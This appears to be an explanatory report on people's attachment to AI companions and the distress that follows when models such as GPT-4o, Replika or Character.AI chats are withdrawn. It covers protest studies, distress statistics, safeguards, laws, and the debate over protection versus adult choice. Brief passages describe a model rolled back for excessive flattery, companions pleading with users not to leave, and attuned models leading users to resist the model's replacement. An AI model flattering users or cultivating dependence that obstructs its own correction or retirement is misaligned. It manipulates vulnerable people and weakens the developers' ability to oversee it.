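OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o from most users, then restored it for paying customers within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o permanently on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure excludes anyone who would have chosen GPT-4o but didn't pay.

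In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, moving Rui's instructions and memories to another model would not have preserved him.

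Lai also found that people who described the change as forced on them often protested in terms of rights. Such language appeared in 52% of the posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The first group had only 31 posts, and complaints about coercion are already close in meaning to demands for rights. Still, talk of friendship and grief was no more common in that group, which suggests that anger at the company and sorrow over the companion are partly separate reactions.

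Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026 and found that posting grew to a peak around the final retirement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Posts also cited its style (31%), users' rights (29%) or the lack of an equivalent (28%), and many gave two reasons. Much of the protest therefore had little to do with love, and not everyone who used the hashtag should be counted as an attached user.

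GPT-4o's first removal is also the clearest case so far of users making it harder for a developer to withdraw a model, which links attachment to corrigibility. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers this a safety concern in itself, because a model good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its replacement. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when customers asked, without the model itself having to resist removal. The company did so even though it had already had to roll back one update to the model for excessive flattery.

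### Measuring the grief

In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper that Boles describes, Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared the Replika and ChatGPT changes by classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

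The rise was about twice as large for Replika. De Freitas's team considered this consistent with the app's focus on intimacy, but the two events differed in other ways. Replika gave no warning before its companions began refusing sex, whereas OpenAI had advertised the release of GPT-5 and soon gave paying users their old model back. Two events are too few to tell which difference mattered.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These are not percentages of all posts or of all users. A word count would presumably also include posts by people worried about another member.

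Do and colleagues had enough data to model 19 of their 30 events. They used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. To allow for whatever else was happening at the time, they used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls. The table gives the immediate change in the odds that a post showed each kind of distress. A dash means the researchers found no effect they considered reliable.

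| Sign of distress | Average event | Extra change if users lost something that sustained the relationship | Extra change if the company offered no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

The increases are relative, so they look larger than they are. If 100 posts in every 10,000 showed suicidal expression before an average event, about 111 would afterwards. The estimate is also uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The comparison between events is more useful, because it suggests that what users lose matters more than how much of the product changes. The 2023 Replika event counts as a serious loss even though the app kept running, whereas removing an app from the iPhone does not if its website stays open.

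Some of the distress, especially stress, eased within the two weeks. This could mean that people adjusted after a short shock, or that upset people left the forum.

### What posts by upset users can't show

All of these studies count posts, and the people who post most are unlikely to be typical. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's collection averaged ten posts each. People who didn't mind moving to GPT-5, or who were relieved to be rid of a habit, had no reason to use the hashtag. Protesters who want a company to reverse its decision also have good reason to describe their loss as vividly as possible.

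The mix of people posting can also change. If a forum normally attracts cheerful screenshots and a removal brings in hundreds of grieving users who had never posted before, the share of sad posts will jump even if nobody feels worse than their posts suggest. Do and colleagues probably also overstate the typical effect because, apart from changes that cut off access completely, they mostly included only those that users were recorded objecting to.

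The most important unknown is what would have happened if the companion had stayed. Grief is good evidence of attachment, but people also grieve after leaving a partner who was bad for them. A user who cried for a week in August 2025 might have been sleeping better by Christmas, or might have lost the one thing that was keeping them going. Two weeks or a month of posts can't show which happened.

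Some users discovered their dependence through the change. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) quotes a participant who said that the biggest concern was "how dependent I am emotionally on GPT", and who described the shock when GPT-4o disappeared. Another described the companion "being ripped out of my arms". Both might have reported being content in a questionnaire a month earlier.

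### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, Character.AI said it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day at first and less time later, according to Fortune (2025). It also promised new age checks and other ways for teenagers to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

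A bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that the ban might itself lead some children to harm themselves, and asked California to issue a public warning. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports both the professor's warning and the company's reply that it was acting gradually and had consulted experts on teenagers' safety. The worry had some basis, since Sewell Setzer became despondent when his mother took away his phone. She later interpreted his reaction as a blend of withdrawal and grief.

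The effects of Character.AI's ban on users under 18 are known mostly from anecdotes. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who was losing "the memories I had with these bots" and another teenager who had cried for days. *How do teens really use AI companions?*, an article by researchers in Child Magazines, adds that the ban ended a good deal of playful and creative use. These accounts don't show whether teenagers as a group became better or worse off, or how many moved to another app.

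The ban would allow a much better study. It took companions away from users one month short of 18 but not from those one month past it, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. Researchers could compare their mood, sleep and friendships six months later. Errors in the age checks would make the comparison less precise, but it would still be useful.

### Reminders, refusals and breaks

The easiest safeguard to add is a reminder that the companion is software. It should help people who don't know this, as Thongbue Wongbandue apparently didn't, but most people with AI partners already know. There seems to be no trial of reminders among people with AI partners. A reminder could also do harm at the wrong moment. A woman who tells her companion about suicidal thoughts because she has nobody else might take "I'm only a program" as confirmation that she is alone.

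Refusing romance carries a similar risk if the chatbot turns cold as it refuses. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some users complained that this broke off established conversations and moved them away from the model they wanted for emotional support. We don't know whether the switch made anyone safer. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. The trial didn't test refusing romance, but its result is a reason to separate refusal from coldness, since a chatbot can decline to be someone's girlfriend and still be kind.

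The evidence on breaks is better, but it comes mostly from people who used ChatGPT for work. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Hours of daily use made no difference. In the two-week group, 42% said their social lives had improved, about as many noticed little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed results. These participants had also agreed to stop, unlike someone who is suddenly locked out of a conversation with an AI partner.

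Many people also stop using AI companions even when nothing restricts their access. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The share could be higher or lower among those who didn't reply.

There is little direct evidence that steering users towards other people works. The trial in which students became less lonely by texting a fellow student shows the value of human contact, but it doesn't show that people call a friend when a chatbot advises it. The advice could also seem dismissive to someone with no friends to call.

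### Age checks and better endings

When a restriction is meant for children, the accuracy of age checks affects which users lose their companions. If Replika had been able to reliably tell children from adults in 2023, it could have met the Italian regulator's concern without ending adults' relationships. In most markets, OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18, and Character.AI built its own system for its ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how well that would work. Errors can give children access to companions and cause adults to lose theirs.

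Advance notice may make losing a companion easier. *No Time to Say Goodbye* tested this with 26 people, who talked to an AI companion that ended the conversation either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the difference was largest among people who had felt a stronger bond. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size, and losing a companion someone has just met is a poor model for losing a partner of two years.

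The evidence that notice helps users is weaker outside the laboratory. Do and colleagues found no reliable difference in immediate distress between changes that companies had properly announced and those they hadn't, although signs of depression rose faster afterwards when users had no proper warning. GPT-4o's users got two weeks' notice of its final retirement and protested more than they had in August, but by then they had six months' practice in organising, and this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Many users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed after about a week's notice, still described the loss as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere.

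The evidence for practical help is somewhat stronger, since loneliness rose more when companies offered none. Such help might include an export of old chats, temporary access to the previous model or a way to move the persona. Companies that provide it may also handle the rest of the change better, so the help may not explain the whole difference. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that grief for a companion is hard to resolve because the loss is ambiguous: the persona is gone, but the app still opens and replies. It proposes gradual "sunset" modes and a space where users can look back on the relationship and then turn to other people. Nobody has yet tested whether these designs help.

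### What laws and company policies cover

Recent laws focus on disclosure, suicide and children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. For users it knows are minors, a company must repeat this notice at least every three hours during continuing use and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires notices at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours for users of any age. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

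Neither law prohibits a chatbot from telling an adult that it loves them or regulates how a company discontinues a companion. Notices every three hours are also the safeguard with the least evidence for attached users. In an exchange as short as Wongbandue's, the user would see only the notice at the start.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious. It also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with users not to leave might fall under that ban, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm.

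In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that come closer to addressing the problems users describe. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave an emotional companion, and advance notice before a provider withdraws a function.

Companies restrict AI companions mainly by age and sexual content. OpenAI bans romantic role play for users it believes are under 18, and in January 2026 it said it was still working towards a version of ChatGPT that would allow adults more freedom. Character.AI excludes minors from open-ended chat but lets adults have romances. Meta has restricted what minors can do with its chatbots. xAI has been the most permissive, launching its companion Ani. Anthropic's usage policy bans erotic chat, but people still fall in love with Claude. Rules about sexual content are much easier to write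 than rules about love, but they cover only part of romantic attachment.

### Protection or adult choice

The argument for protection is strongest for children and for adults who no longer have much control over their use of companions. It also applies, less strongly, to other adults, because people can't easily consent in advance to a dependence they don't notice until the companion disappears. When a company keeps an unusually flattering model running for the customers who love it most, it leaves the model with the people most strongly affected by it.

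However, adults often make riskier romantic choices without needing permission, and many users of companions say they are better off. One of Lai's protesters wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Restricting companions to protect a few people would take a partner away from thousands, and nobody has yet produced good enough evidence to justify that.

Even without regulation, users wouldn't control their companions. Companies decided when to change Replika and GPT-4o, and one woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues said she had trembled at the thought of losing her partner to "the edicts of the platform". Respect for adult choice doesn't oblige a company to run an old model forever, but if adults may love a companion, they have a reasonable claim to fair warning and a copy of their chats when the company withdraws it.

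The two sides agree on more than their arguments suggest. Companions can stop pressuring users, such as by pleading with them not to leave, and still offer affection to adults who want it. Stricter rules for children don't affect adults if the age checks work. The conflict is over affectionate companions for adults who may be vulnerable. A company retiring a model could test how the length and manner of an ending affect these users by randomly assigning them two weeks' notice, three months' notice, or three months' notice with help moving their persona. Six months later, it could ask all of them how they were sleeping, whom they were seeing and whether they had found a replacement.
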